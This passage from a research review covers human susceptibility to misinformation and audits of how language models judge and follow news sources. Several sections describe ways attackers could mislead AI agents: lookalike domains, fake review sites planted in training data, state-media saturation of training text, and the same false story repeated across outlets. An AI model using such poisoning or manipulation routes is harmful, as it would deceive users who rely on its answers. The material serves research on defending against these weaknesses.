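Familiarity had by far the largest effect on belief in the US data. However, only six of the 31 experiments measured it, and they did so by asking people what they recognised. Other experiments create familiarity by first showing participants some statements, often during an unrelated task such as rating how interesting the statements are. Participants later judge the truth of a mix of old and new statements, and they tend to rate the old ones as truer. Psychologists call this the illusory truth effect. The leading explanation is that repeated statements are easier to process, and people mistake that ease for a sign of truth.

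Ye, Attali and colleagues (2026), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect*, combined 182 such studies with 31,184 participants. After correcting for signs that journals had favoured positive results, they estimated the effect at 0.37 standard deviations. It was smaller for news headlines, at 0.17. Repetition increased belief in true and false statements about equally, so it mainly makes people more believing without helping them tell true from false. Rewording a statement did not clearly weaken the effect, so spreading one claim across many websites in different words may still make people more likely to believe it.

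Repetition also makes conspiracy theories seem slightly more true. *Does repetition increase perceived truth equally for conspiracy and trivia statements?* (Bowes and Fazio, 2026) matched 36 conspiracy statements with 36 false trivia statements that people had found equally plausible. Its 296 American participants rated half of the statements for interest, then judged the truth of all 72 on a six-point scale. The average truth rating was 2.83 for new conspiracy statements and 2.91 for repeated ones, compared with 2.80 and 2.95 for trivia. These differences are small, but they followed a single earlier viewing, and a propagandist can repeat a claim many times.

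The effect also occurs with real headlines over longer periods. In three nationally representative surveys, Lyons (2023) had people rate political headlines and then showed them half of the headlines again about two weeks later. Repetition influenced people over 60 the most, though the differences between age groups were quite small. Older adults may therefore judge headlines better overall but still rely slightly more on familiarity.

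Believing false information more strongly doesn't always change what people plan to do. *Measuring the effects of misinformation exposure and beliefs on behavioural intentions* (2022) found that people who had seen false anti-vaccine headlines several times rated them as more accurate than people who had seen them once (an average of 2.56 versus 2.18). The two groups' intentions to get vaccinated were no different.

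Judging whether a claim is true when first seeing it seems to offer some protection against the effect of repetition. In *An initial accuracy focus reduces the effect of prior exposure* (2020), repetition raised belief in headlines among people who had first rated them for interest, but not among those who had first rated them for truthfulness. Ye and colleagues found the same pattern across the literature, with a repetition effect of 0.10 after an initial truth judgement and 0.42 after an unrelated task. But the protection appears to wear off after about two days, and warning people that some statements might be false made no clear difference.

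Telling people that particular statements were false worked much better, and on average made repeated statements seem less true than new ones. Effective cues included those about the source's reliability. But such a cue might be a rule that everything a certain voice says is false, and real websites are not that consistent.

### Searching online to check a story

Searching online to check a false story can make people more likely to believe it. Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues (2023) found this effect in five experiments with Americans, reported in *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity*.

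The researchers chose popular articles from both mainstream and low-quality outlets, usually within two or three days of publication, and had six professional fact-checkers rate them. Some experiments compared people encouraged to search with people who were not. In others, the same people judged an article before and after searching. The table gives the percentage-point change in how often searchers rated each kind of article as true. Subtracting the first change from the second gives the change in a simple measure of discernment.

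| Experiment | False articles | True articles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Separate groups, new articles | +5.7 | +7.2 | +1.5 |
| 2. Same people, new articles | +7.1 | +2.1 | −5.0 |
| 3. Same people, three to six months later | +6.6 | +4.7 | −1.9 |
| 4. Same people, COVID-19 articles | +6.7 | +3.0 | −3.7 |
| 5. Separate groups, Google search required | +10.7 | +15.0 | +4.3 |

Searching raised belief in false articles in every experiment. It also tended to raise belief in true ones, though in experiments 2 and 4 that increase could be due to chance. The last column therefore shows a milder effect than the headline result. In the two experiments with separate groups, searching seems to have made people more likely to believe articles in general, and perhaps slightly better at telling true from false. It did more harm when people had already judged an article. In the second experiment,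 17.6% of those who had correctly called an article false changed their answer to true after searching, while only 5.8% of those who had wrongly called it true changed their answer to false.

To find out why, the researchers had participants in the fifth experiment install software that recorded their Google results. Among people checking a false article, 38% saw at least one link to an unreliable news site, compared with 15% of those checking a true one. Belief in false articles rose among people whose results were at least 10% unreliable, but neither rose nor fell among people who saw only very reliable sites. This suggests that good search results do less to correct false beliefs than one might hope. The comparison can't prove that bad results caused the false beliefs, because people who get bad results may differ in other ways.

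What people found depended a lot on their search terms. When they pasted in a false article's headline or web address, 77% of searches returned at least one unreliable site, compared with 21% of other searches. People with lower digital literacy were more likely to search this way. One false article warned of an "engineered famine" caused by lockdowns and vaccine mandates. Among searches that mentioned famine, 63% of those that included the word "engineered" returned an unreliable site, while none of the others did. Reputable outlets had no reason to use the phrase, so nearly all the pages that used it came from people promoting the story. Researchers call this lack of reliable results a data void. An AI agent that copies a distinctive phrase from the user's question into its own searches could get similarly unreliable results.

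Searching does sometimes help. In *COVID-19 misinformation on YouTube* (2023), 104 people watched misleading videos and then searched online. Their average rating of the content's credibility fell from 2.2 to 1.9 after they searched. That study was much smaller, and its participants already thought little of the videos before searching.

### Whether information about the source helps

Telling people more about who is making a claim might help them judge it. The two large reviews disagree about whether showing the source of a headline has any effect. Sultan and colleagues found that it clearly improved discernment, especially among Republicans, while Pfänder and Altay found no significant difference. Both reviews mostly compared experiments that showed sources with experiments that did not, and those experiments also used different headlines and participants, so the question remains open.

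The name of a source can also mislead. According to *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation* (2025), a consensus statement from the American Psychological Association, conservatives rated misinformation from conservative sources as more accurate than liberals did, and liberals did the same with liberal sources. This was partly because each side found its own sources more credible.

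An expert's rating of a source should be more informative than the source's name alone. The company NewsGuard employs journalists to score news sites from 0 to 100 on nine criteria, such as whether a site corrects its errors and discloses its owners. Its browser extension puts a green shield beside links to sites that score 60 or more and a red one beside links to sites that score less. In *News credibility labels have limited average effects on news diet quality* (2022), Aslett, Guess and colleagues encouraged a randomly chosen group of Americans to install the extension in the early summer of 2020. They surveyed 3,337 people and tracked the web browsing of 968 of them.

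Most people in the encouraged group installed the extension, and 80% passed checks at both the start and the end. Yet after three to four weeks, the encouraged group's news diets were no better on average than the control group's. They were also no less likely to believe false claims about COVID-19 or the Black Lives Matter movement, and no more likely to trust reliable media. The trial was large enough to rule out even small average effects.

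The labels may have helped the tenth of participants with the worst news diets. The average reliability score of what they read rose by 5.4% during the trial and by 8.6% in the two weeks after the labels stopped working. The researchers had not planned this analysis and the group was small, so the result is promising but not conclusive. The labels had little chance to influence everyone else, because the typical participant spent only a few seconds a day on Google's results pages, where the shields would have let them compare several sites at once.

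Labels might work better when people have a personal reason to care. *Source-credibility information and social norms improve truth discernment* (2024) reports gains in a simulated social network, where sharing dubious posts could harm a participant's reputation, a risk that someone reading the news alone doesn't face.

Another option is to teach people lateral reading, which means leaving a page to see what others say about its source. Sultan and colleagues list it among the techniques known to improve people's judgements of news and make them more cautious. The search experiments don't contradict this, because participants were evaluating an article rather than looking up its publisher. A publisher can fill the results for a phrase it invented more easily than it can control what others write about it. This is a reason to search for the source's name, though doing so would help less with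 new or obscure sites. Better instructions alone may not be enough, since Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues tried different wording for theirs and got similar results.

### Ratings from the crowd

Ordinary people judge whole news sites surprisingly well when their ratings are averaged. Pennycook and Rand (2019), in *Fighting misinformation*, asked about 2,000 Americans in two surveys how much they trusted 60 sites, including mainstream outlets, hyperpartisan sites and sites that published blatantly false stories. With Democrats and Republicans given equal weight, the average ratings had a correlation of 0.90 with those of professional fact-checkers, where 1 would be perfect agreement.

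In a survey described in MIT News' *Want to squelch fake news?*, Democrats and Republicans disagreed mainly about how much to trust mainstream outlets. Democrats gave these outlets an average of 2.9 out of 5 and Republicans gave them 2.3. Both gave hyperpartisan sites 1.8, while fake news sites got 1.9 from Democrats and 1.7 from Republicans. Republicans even trusted MSNBC, which many of them saw as left-leaning, more than the right-wing site Breitbart. Ratings like these would be more useful for identifying the worst sources than for choosing among the best.

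Much of the crowd's accuracy came from people who had never heard of the sites they were rating. When Pennycook and Rand left out ratings by people unfamiliar with a site, the crowd's ratings became much less accurate, because the people who know a fake news site tend to be the people who like it. Distrusting unfamiliar names is a good rule when most unfamiliar sites are bad, but it would also count against an excellent specialist journal or a new local newspaper, a serious drawback for an agent that has to answer specialist questions. Pennycook and Rand suggest showing people sample articles before they rate a site. Their results apply only to the United States, and Rand cautions that they may not hold where the press is less free.

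### How much false news people meet, and the cost of doubting more

Most people seldom visit unreliable news sites. In the two to three weeks before the NewsGuard trial, more than 65% of the participants whose browsing was tracked visited none. Fewer than 12% made at least 5% of their news visits to such sites. These figures leave out whatever people saw in their social media feeds without clicking, so they understate exposure somewhat.

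A small group also spreads much of the false information. *The Role of AI Agents for Online Information Disorders* (Pierri, 2025) describes research on vaccine misinformation on Twitter in which about 800 verified accounts were responsible for 35% of reshares each day. Pfänder and Altay suggest that people may protect themselves more by avoiding sources with a bad reputation than by spotting falsehoods.

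Because most of the news that people read is true, making them more suspicious can easily do more harm than good. If someone reads 95 true stories and 5 false ones, a warning that makes them 10 percentage points less likely to believe each story will lead them, on average, to reject 9.5 more true stories and 0.5 more false ones. Believing a false story can do more harm than believing a true one does good, but the warning helps overall only if the harm is more than 19 times as large as the good.

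Pfänder and Altay cite evidence that media literacy tips, fact-checks and educational games can reduce belief in false news but also make people doubt true news more. Actively considering opposing evidence may have the same side effect. Hubeny and colleagues found that people who did this were more discerning, but in *Investigating the long-term impact of misinformation interventions in upper secondary education* (2025), pupils who scored highly on the same trait simply gave lower ratings to both true and false news. Tests of interventions and of AI agents should therefore include true items.

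### Judging an AI's answer

These experiments asked people to judge headlines, articles, videos and websites, so they are only indirect evidence of how well people judge an AI's answers. Pierri argues that people see AI as neutral and authoritative, which makes its mistakes more credible than they should be, and that its polished style makes false information look believable. He does not measure either effect, but both are plausible. Sultan and colleagues cite studies in which objective-sounding language and official-looking websites swayed even professors, and chatbots write in objective-sounding language by default.

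AI answers also remove some of the conditions under which people are good at spotting false information. Participants in headline experiments know they are supposed to judge accuracy. The people tested on Shah and Ozgur's invented web knew this too, and they resisted the false article far better than the models did. Someone who asks a chatbot how to cancel a subscription has not been asked to judge accuracy. Users could open the cited pages, but people who spend a few seconds a day on search results seem unlikely to do so often.

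Avoiding disreputable sites also protects users less when an agent chooses the pages. If users then check the answer by searching for its most distinctive phrase, they may well find the pages that misled the agent and take them as confirmation.

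## How well language models rate the credibility of sources

If an AI agent could recognise unreliable websites, its user would have less checking to do. The simplest way to test this ability is to name a website and ask a language model how credible it is. Models are good at spotting the worst news sites. But they reject many sound ones, have little information about obscure ones, and give ratings that match each other much more closely than they match those of human experts.

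### Rating a site from its address

*Accuracy and Political Bias of News Source Credibility Ratings* (Yang and Menczer, 2023) is the broadest test. Its 2025 revision covers nine models from OpenAI, Google and Meta, including GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1. Yang and Menczer gave each model only a site's address and asked for a rating from 0 (very low credibility) to 1 (very high), with a short explanation. A model was supposed to answer −1 if it had no information about the site. All nine models rated Reuters at least 0.9 and described it as a well-established or highly reputable news organisation.

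Yang and Menczer compared the models' ratings with a list that Hause Lin and colleagues had compiled from six sets of expert ratings. The six include ratings from NewsGuard and from Media Bias/Fact Check, a website that rates outlets for factual reporting and political bias. After removing sites that seemed inactive, Yang and Menczer had 7,523 left to test.

Spearman's rank correlation measures how similarly two raters order the same items, from 1 (the same order) through 0 (no relation) to −1 (the reverse order). Only 3,077 of the sites (40.9%) received a rating from every model. On those sites, the correlation averaged 0.79 between two models but only 0.50 between a model and the experts. Roughly, this means that for two sites picked at random, two models would agree on which was more credible about four times in five, while a model and the experts would agree about two times in three.

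Larger models did only slightly better. The correlation with the experts' ratings was 0.45 for the smallest Llama 3.1 model and 0.53 for the largest, and it was 0.52 for GPT-4o mini and 0.55 for GPT-4o.

### Sites the models do not know

All nine models declined more often to rate unpopular sites than popular ones, and among models from the same company, the larger ones declined more often. This was usually a strength. Yang and Menczer checked the answers for 200 sites by hand and found that smaller models made more clear mistakes. Models sometimes confused a site with a different organisation or rated a site they had failed to identify.

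The address aldf.com, for instance, belongs to the American Lyme Disease Foundation. Five of the nine models misidentified it as the site of the Animal Legal Defense Fund, whose address is aldf.org, and rated the site's credibility 0.8 or higher. OpenAI's o1-mini attributed it to an "American Lebanese Democratic Federation" and gave it 0.7. Only GPT-4o, GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Flash labelled the site as unknown.

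Nobody was trying to deceive the models in this case, but a fraudster could exploit the same confusion by registering an address that resembles a respected organisation's. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (2026) warns that models do not reliably connect the different forms a source's identity can take, which attackers could exploit by inventing deceptive forms.

Models also guess a site's credibility from the words in its address. Eldifrawi and colleagues asked Llama 3.3 about sites that had appeared recently. It gave gooddaytemple.com a low rating, partly because the name seemed vague, and this guess matched the site's low rating from Media Bias/Fact Check. But Llama misjudged migrationcenter.co.uk, another low-credibility site, after assuming from the name that it dealt with immigration and visas. Publishers choose their own site names, so a dishonest one could easily improve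 its rating from a model that judges by names.

Among the sites that models rated, Yang and Menczer found no clear link between a site's popularity and the accuracy of its rating. But the models did not rate many of the sites they had the least information about, so this result doesn't show that they can rate little-known sites reliably.

An agent also needs a rule for sites it can't rate. *CRED-1* (2026), a public dataset of websites with known credibility problems, advises developers to treat any site missing from it as unknown rather than reliable. Treating missing sites as unreliable would penalise good new and specialist sites.

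### Why agreement between models proves little

A developer might hope to correct these errors by asking several models and averaging their answers. This would have failed for aldf.com, since most of the models made the same mistake. The correlations suggest that the problem is general. If n raters each have a correlation of e with the experts and m with each other, then the correlation between their average and the experts is approximately:

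e ÷ √(1/n + (1 − 1/n) × m)

The correlation between models was 0.79, which means that they share most of their errors. Averaging all nine models therefore gives a correlation with the experts of only about 0.55, barely better than the 0.50 for a single model. If the models made independent errors, any two would have a correlation of only about 0.25 with each other (0.50 × 0.50), and averaging all nine would raise the correlation with the experts to about 0.87, because many of the errors would cancel out.

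Yang and Menczer suspect that the models agree so closely because they learned from much of the same text. If so, a second model's opinion probably adds little new information. Averaging worked much better for the people Pennycook and Rand surveyed, presumably because people differ more in their reading and their politics. Their average ratings had a correlation of 0.90 with those of fact-checkers.

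In *Evaluating Credibility and Political Bias in LLMs for News Outlets in Bangladesh*, Prama and Islam (2025) found the same pattern when they asked nine models about Bangladesh's 20 most popular outlets. The average correlation was 0.72 between models but 0.45 between models and journalism experts. The sample of outlets is small, but the figures are very close to those from the much larger audit.

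### What the models go by

Loru, Nudo and colleagues (2025), in *The simulation of judgment in LLMs*, gave six models the homepage text of 2,286 news sites and asked whether each outlet was reliable. The models recognised between 85% and 97% of the sites that NewsGuard considers unreliable, but they were worse at recognising reliable ones. GPT-4o mini rated 32% of the reliable sites as unreliable, and Llama 4 Maverick 35%.

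False alarms matter a lot for an agent because most of the sites it finds may be reliable. If 95 out of every 100 were, GPT-4o mini would discard about 30 good sites to keep out at most five bad ones.

Loru and colleagues asked the models to list keywords that had influenced their ratings. For unreliable sites, the models often listed politically charged terms such as "trump", "biden" and "deep state". For reliable ones, they listed terms related to editorial standards and transparency, and two of the models emphasised "local news". These lists are weak evidence of what the ratings depended on, because a model's explanation may not describe what produced its rating. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* reports that when models rate sources directly, they often give credentials such as an outlet's age and popularity a different importance from the one their choices imply.

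Loru and colleagues got better evidence by removing the homepage text. When the models had only the site's address, Gemini's F1 score (a measure of accuracy on which 1 is perfect) fell from 0.86 to 0.78, and GPT's fell from 0.79 to 0.77. The models may have used the text when they had it, but they could do nearly as well from what they already associated with the site's name.

Liao and Cao (2026) isolated the effect of a newspaper's name more cleanly in *Brand-as-Memory*. They showed screenshots of identical news articles, with only the newspaper's name changed, to Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small model that can read images. They then asked it whether this was a credible, trustworthy news source. The model's odds of answering yes ranged from about 550 to 1 in favour for The New York Times to about 100 to 1 against for the National Enquirer. Its ranking of the eight outlets tested had a correlation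 of 0.88 with Media Bias/Fact Check's, but it made some mistakes, such as placing the Daily Mail above the Daily Mirror.

When a source had a respected name, the model also judged it credible despite warning signs in the article. Liao and Cao treat this as a failure of reliability, but it is partly a result of their question, which was about the source and not the article. Someone who reads one poor article in The New York Times could reasonably still think the newspaper is credible. It would be more worrying if a model believed the article because a respected newspaper published it.

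Asking a model to follow an explicit procedure may not prevent false alarms. Loru and colleagues built an agent from Gemini 2.0 Flash that chose five criteria from a list of six, read an outlet's homepage and up to two articles, scored each criterion and then gave a verdict. Fifty volunteers in Rome followed the same steps. Of the 27 Italian outlets that both the agent and the volunteers assessed, the agent identified all the unreliable ones but again had trouble recognising the reliable ones. The volunteers' verdicts were not meaningfully related to NewsGuard's. The agent consistently ranked transparency about ownership among its top three criteria, as a professional fact-checker might, whereas the volunteers rarely chose it and paid more attention to tone and writing quality.

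Another approach is to replace the overall verdict with several narrow questions. *Evaluation of Reliability Criteria for News Publishers with Large Language Models* (Pratelli, Bianchi and colleagues, 2025) compared how GPT-4o and three human experts rated 352 Italian news articles on six criteria. It measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two raters agree no more often than chance and 1 when they always agree. GPT-4o agreed well with the experts on whether an article negatively targeted a person or group (0.71). It agreed poorly on bias (0.21) and sensational language (0.17), because it saw more of both than the experts did. Reducing the possible answers from four to two raised these figures to 0.48 and 0.55, since most disagreements had been between neighbouring answers.

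Separate scores let a user see why a site did badly and decide whether to care. But an article's text can't show who funds its publisher or whether the publisher corrects its errors, so Pratelli and colleagues left such criteria out. The remaining criteria mostly concern style and presentation, and someone who plants false information can easily write a calm article with an accurate headline and a factual-looking summary at the top.

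### Political bias

Yang and Menczer tested for political bias on 2,683 sites, which they classed as left-leaning or right-leaning according to whether Democrats or Republicans shared them more on Twitter. They measured how far each model's rating of a site was above or below the experts' rating. Seven of the nine models favoured left-leaning sites by this measure, while GPT-4 and o1-mini showed no significant bias.

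The researchers shifted the ratings by adding one line to the prompt. All nine models favoured right-leaning sites when told to identify as Republicans, and eight favoured left-leaning sites when told to identify as Democrats. Telling the models to identify as Independents removed any significant bias from five of them and brought the ratings of all nine slightly closer to the experts'. The experiment also suggests that an agent could rate the same newspaper differently for two users if it knew how they voted.

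Loru and colleagues found a similar lean in the six models they tested, which wrongly rejected reliable right-leaning outlets more often than reliable outlets of the centre or left. They doubt that this reflects a partisan preference. They think the models have probably read a lot of text in which extreme right-wing language and misinformation appear together, and so misjudge reliable conservative journalism as unreliable. Prama and Islam found that six of nine models gave higher ratings to Bangladeshi outlets favouring the Awami League, a party the researchers describe as left-leaning.

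Models might also lean left because the experts do. To investigate this, Wenzel Neves, Jakob and Schmitt (2026), in *News Credibility Assessment by LLMs and Humans*, compared three freely downloadable models with Media Bias/Fact Check and with surveys of the public. The table gives the rank correlations between their credibility ratings of 27 well-known US outlets.

| | Experts | Democrats | Independents | Republicans |
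|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three models | 0.80 to 0.84 | 0.36 to 0.44 | −0.05 to 0.14 | −0.24 to −0.01 |
| Experts | – | 0.72 | 0.77 | −0.47 |

The models were much closer to the experts than to any group of voters, and the experts were much closer to Democrats and Independents than to Republicans. Wenzel Neves and colleagues conclude that apparent left-wing bias in a model may only be agreement with experts. This can't be the whole explanation, because Yang and Menczer found that models favoured left-leaning sites even after allowing for the experts' ratings. The figures are also imprecise because there are so few outlets, and the −0.47 is not statistically significant.

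These models' ratings agreed with the experts' far more closely than those of Yang and Menczer's models did (at least 0.80, compared with 0.50). The choice of outlets probably explains much of the difference, because a list of well-known outlets leaves out the thousands of minor sites that are barely covered in a model's training data.

### Where the ratings come from

A model's rating of a newspaper presumably comes from its training text, including what people have written about the newspaper. Anyone who can put a lot of text online may therefore be able to influence that rating. The best evidence for this kind of influence concerns governments. In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) traced how Chinese state media affects what models write about China.

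In a public collection of training text, about 3.1 million Chinese-language documents, or 1.64% of the total, closely matched articles that the Chinese state had scripted or selected. That is roughly 41 times the number of documents from Chinese-language Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, the share was as high as 24%. Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so a developer who excluded those sites would still have left most of the material in.

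The researchers then tested whether such text changes a model's answers. They gave Llama 2, a model with little Chinese in its training data, further training on the scripted articles. After 6,400 examples, almost 80% of its answers to Chinese-language questions about China's politics were more favourable to the government than the original model's. Ordinary Chinese web text had a weaker effect.

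Commercial models showed a pattern consistent with this. When the researchers asked GPT-3.5 the same political questions in Chinese and English, human judges found the Chinese answer more favourable to China in 75.3% of cases, compared with about half for questions on other subjects. Across 37 other countries, models tended to describe a government more favourably in the country's own language if the press there was less free. That comparison can't prove that state media caused the difference, but the training experiment makes that explanation more likely. The team later repeated the main audits on newer models, and the results largely held.

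The study measured attitudes towards governments, not ratings of news sources, but a similar process could easily affect both, since a model learns about a broadcaster and a president from the same text. The language a user asks in may also matter. Wenzel Neves and colleagues found that switching between English and German made little difference to ratings, but both languages have a large and varied press, so the result may not hold for languages without one.

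Attackers could imitate state media on a smaller scale. Yang and Menczer suggest that attackers might create fake websites that review news sources, hoping that models would learn from them. This would be slower and less certain than planting a page in search results, because developers choose what to train on and release new models only occasionally. But a false reputation learned this way would influence answers even if the agent never retrieved the fake reviews.

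Models can also acquire preferences for certain sources when developers train them to carry out tasks. *Source Preference in the Wild* (Song, Park and colleagues, 2026) studied 12 models that searched for items such as products, hotels and academic papers. It found that rewarding a model for picking better items can teach it to judge them by their source as a shortcut. A model can also fall back on preconceptions about a source when information about an item is missing. Supplying that information weakened the preference, which suggests that an agent should look for more facts before it relies on a source's name.

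### Newer models and web search

Most of the models in these audits are old. GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 and Llama 3.1 all came out in 2024, and much stronger models have replaced them. Some work from 2026 covers related questions. *Are LLMs More Skeptical of Entertainment News?* (2026) collected credibility scores from GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek-V3.2, but for individual articles and without web search. *AuthorityBench* (2026) asks models to score a website's authority from 0 to 9, with or without text from the site, but its definition of authority includes public recognition, which does not guarantee accuracy. *WildSEEK* (2026) measures the credibility of the sites that models retrieve when they search, which is a different skill from rating a given site.

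No one seems to have audited the leading 2026 models on thousands of websites, with and without search. Newer models will probably recognise more sites, but it is harder to predict whether they will also rate familiar sites more accurately. Yang and Menczer found little benefit from size and none from the extra reasoning of o1-mini, which made more clear-cut mistakes than OpenAI's other models. But Liao and Cao found that larger models ranked the eight outlets in their study more as people do.

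Web search should help most with obscure sites. A model that looked up aldf.com could easily have learned who runs it. But search would also show the model what the site's owner and friends had written about it, so the improvement would depend on which pages the model read.

### What expert ratings are worth

These audits treat expert ratings as the correct answers, so their results are only as reliable as those ratings. The main argument for trusting the ratings is that experts tend to agree. Lin and colleagues found that the six sets of ratings behind Yang and Menczer's list were highly consistent with one another.

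Some of that agreement is automatic because one of the six sets, the Iffy index of unreliable sources, relies on ratings from another, Media Bias/Fact Check, as the documentation for *CRED-1* explains. Raters also look for similar things. Pratelli and colleagues note that several criteria used by NewsGuard and the Global Disinformation Index, another rating organisation, correspond closely, although there is no generally accepted list. Agreement between organisations that use the same criteria is good evidence that they apply them consistently, but not that they chose the right ones.

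One reasonable objection to the criteria is that many of them measure a publisher's habits, such as naming its owners and correcting its errors, rather than how often its claims are true. A scientist's personal blog could fail several criteria and still be right about nutrition where a newspaper that meets them all is wrong. The share of a site's claims that are false would be a more direct measure, but checking enough claims on thousands of sites would be very expensive.

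Some conservatives in the United States also accuse the raters of political bias. The correlation of −0.47 between experts' and Republicans' ratings suggests that the two groups can disagree strongly, but it doesn't show who is right. Pennycook and Rand's politically balanced crowds offer the experts some support, but those crowds rated many hyperpartisan and fake news sites that both parties distrusted. By contrast, only two of the 47 US and German outlets in the study by Wenzel Neves and colleagues had a low or very low rating for factual reporting from Media Bias/Fact Check. These results suggest that expert ratings are good at identifying the worst sites, but more debatable as a guide to which mainstream outlets are best.

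Expert ratings are also less useful outside the West. *WildSEEK* describes Media Bias/Fact Check as limited to Western sources and recommends replacing it for tests in languages other than English. The site's scale of political bias may fit poorly even for Germany, because it was designed mainly for American politics.

Finally, the models' training data may have included the expert ratings. Wenzel Neves and colleagues searched the models' explanations for the names of the ratings and surveys used in their study, and found at least one in 1.8% of GPT-OSS's explanations, 0.04% of Llama's and none of Mixtral's. A model could also repeat a rating without naming its source. For a well-known newspaper, a memorised rating may be as useful to an agent as a fresh judgement. But memorised ratings would make a model look better than it is at judging sites that no expert has rated, such as a new fake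 shop.

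## Whether models act on credibility when sources disagree

An agent that rates sources well can still follow the wrong one. When two pages disagree about whether a herbicide is safe for dogs, the agent has to notice the disagreement, track who published each page and let that affect its answer. Experiments show that models favour official sources over strangers, but repetition or a confident phrase can often outweigh that preference. Models also make the opposite mistake and rate an argument lower because of who seems to have written it.

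### Measuring which source a model follows

In *Whose Facts Win?*, Jakob Schuster, Vagrant Gautam and Katja Markert tested which sources models believe when two disagree. They invented both the facts and the sources so that a model could not already know the answer or associate a newspaper with a political side. They made 7,440 pairs of tables about 373 fictional people, buildings, events and other entities. The tables in each pair differ in one detail, such as a date of birth, and both versions are equally plausible. The researchers attributed each table to a government agency, a newspaper, a named person or a social media account such as @GrantedMortal7505. Thirteen freely downloadable models then had to choose between the two answers.

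A model may lean towards one answer even when neither table has a source. The researchers therefore measured how much the sources change its choice:

source preference = P(answer, with sources named) − P(answer, without sources)

Suppose one table says that an architect was born in 1961 and the other says 1968. Without sources, the model gives 1961 a probability of 52%. When the researchers credit 1961 to the town's civil registry and 1968 to the social media account @GrantedMortal7505, the probability of 1961 rises to 70%, so the model's preference for the registry on this pair is 18 percentage points. The researchers average this preference over all the pairs, each shown in both orders, to measure how much the model prefers governments to social media accounts.

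The overall ranking put governments first, newspapers second, and people and social media accounts last. Eleven of the 13 models preferred both kinds of institution to both kinds of individual. All 13 also favoured newspapers with larger circulations and accounts with more followers, while a person's age, sex or academic title made little difference. The preference for institutions can be small, though. Gemma 3 4B, one of the smallest models, preferred governments to social media accounts by only 3.4 points.

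This ranking makes sense for dates of birth, since a registry should have the most accurate records of them, but it would not suit every subject. Schuster and colleagues mention a 1951 experiment in which Americans found the physicist Robert Oppenheimer more credible on atomic submarines than the Soviet newspaper Pravda.

The researchers also asked each model directly which of two sources was more credible. Across 15 comparisons and 13 models, the stated preference matched the direction of the model's behaviour in 139 of 195 cases, and was usually stronger than the preference shown in its behaviour. In 38 cases the stated preference was the opposite of the behaviour. For example, Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.1 70B rated older people as more credible but followed younger ones when the tables disagreed. Direct ratings are therefore a fair but unreliable guide to which source a model will follow.

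Nothing in the tables proves either answer right, so a cautious reader might decline to choose. When the researchers added the option "Can't be answered", seven of the 13 models gave it a probability below 4%, with or without sources. Only one model gave the option more than 50% with sources. If an agent gives a single confident answer, the user will not learn that the sources disagreed.

### Recognising the better source without using it

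Those 13 models are small or old by the standards of late 2026. *What Counts as Evidence?* (Zhang, Jiang and Lu, 2026) tested several much newer ones. In its scenarios, two observers give conflicting reports, and the model can see how often each observer's earlier reports were right. The researchers asked which observer had the better record and, separately, which report to accept. They then swapped the two records and changed nothing else. Since nothing else favors either report, a model should accept the one from the observer who now has the better record.

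| Model | Identified the better record | Change in choices after the swap (points) | Effect of independent evidence (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 100% | 100.0 | 0.7 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 100% | 88.3 | 26.9 |
| Grok 4.3 | 100% | 73.0 | 18.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 98.8% | 33.0 | 55.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 6.3 | 70.2 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 99.5% | 0.0 | 0.4 |

All six models could tell which observer was more reliable, but Qwen3.8 did not use that information and GPT-5.4 used it very little. GPT-5.4 responded much more to whether reports rested on separate observations or repeated the same one. GPT-6 Sol instead responded much more to reliability, which suggests that a usually reliable source could mislead it with weak evidence. When given a trusted record that settled the matter, all six models chose correctly at least 96% of the time. The models therefore differed when disputes were unresolved,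 which is when an agent most needs to judge its sources.

Models can also be influenced more by a source's popularity than by its reliability. In *Information Discernment in Large Language Models*, Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues (2026) asked 13 models, including GPT-5, questions with numerical answers, then asked again after telling them that a real news site gave a different figure. Across nearly 670,000 trials, the site's reliability had very little effect on how far models changed their answers, and its popularity had about twice as much. This would presumably favour a popular tabloid over a specialist journal. Newer and larger models were better at moving towards true figures, but no better at favouring reliable sites.

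### Repetition

Repetition makes people more likely to believe a statement, and it has a similar effect on models. Schuster and colleagues set one government source against weaker sources in three ways. A second social media user who agrees with the first should add a little weight to a claim if the two are independent, but one user repeating the claim should add none.

| Evidence against the government source | Average shift in source preference |
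|---|---|
| Two users, each with a separate table | 33.9 points |
| One user, with the same table twice | 30.0 points |
| Two users, named above a single table | 6.2 points |

The models originally preferred the government to the social media account. Repeating the account's table reversed that preference in every model, even when the same account supplied both copies. When two users shared a single table, the models' preferences hardly changed, and they still favored the government. So the models were responding mainly to repeated text and only slightly to the number of people behind it. Telling them to assess credibility and ignore simple repetition helped, but usually did not restore the original ranking.

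*Copies Are Not Confirmations* (Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales, 2026) examined 200,000 English news articles from 2017 to 2019 and linked 18.9% of them to a near-copy at another outlet. Most of the copies came from news agencies, shared ownership or syndication. The researchers then gave four models false claims about invented people. Llama 3.2 3B accepted 6% of the claims when it saw one report and 71% when it saw three identical reports from different outlets. For phi4, a larger model, the acceptance rate rose from 21% to 90%.

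The number of outlets also mattered in this experiment. When all three copies came from one outlet, Llama accepted none of the claims and phi4 accepted 62%. The two studies used different formats and models, so the safest conclusion is that models can mistake either repeated text or a variety of outlet names for confirmation. An attacker can easily supply both by publishing the same story on several websites.

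Stronger models were not clearly safer. Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted 93% of the claims after one report. Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted 64% after one report and 76% after three identical copies, a difference that could be due to chance. It accepted every claim when the three reports were worded differently, and any language model can produce such rewordings in seconds. When it was told in a note that the three identical reports were reprints of one agency story, Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted none of the claims. This looks like an overcorrection, because three reprints are as much evidence as one report, and it had accepted 64% of the claims after one report.

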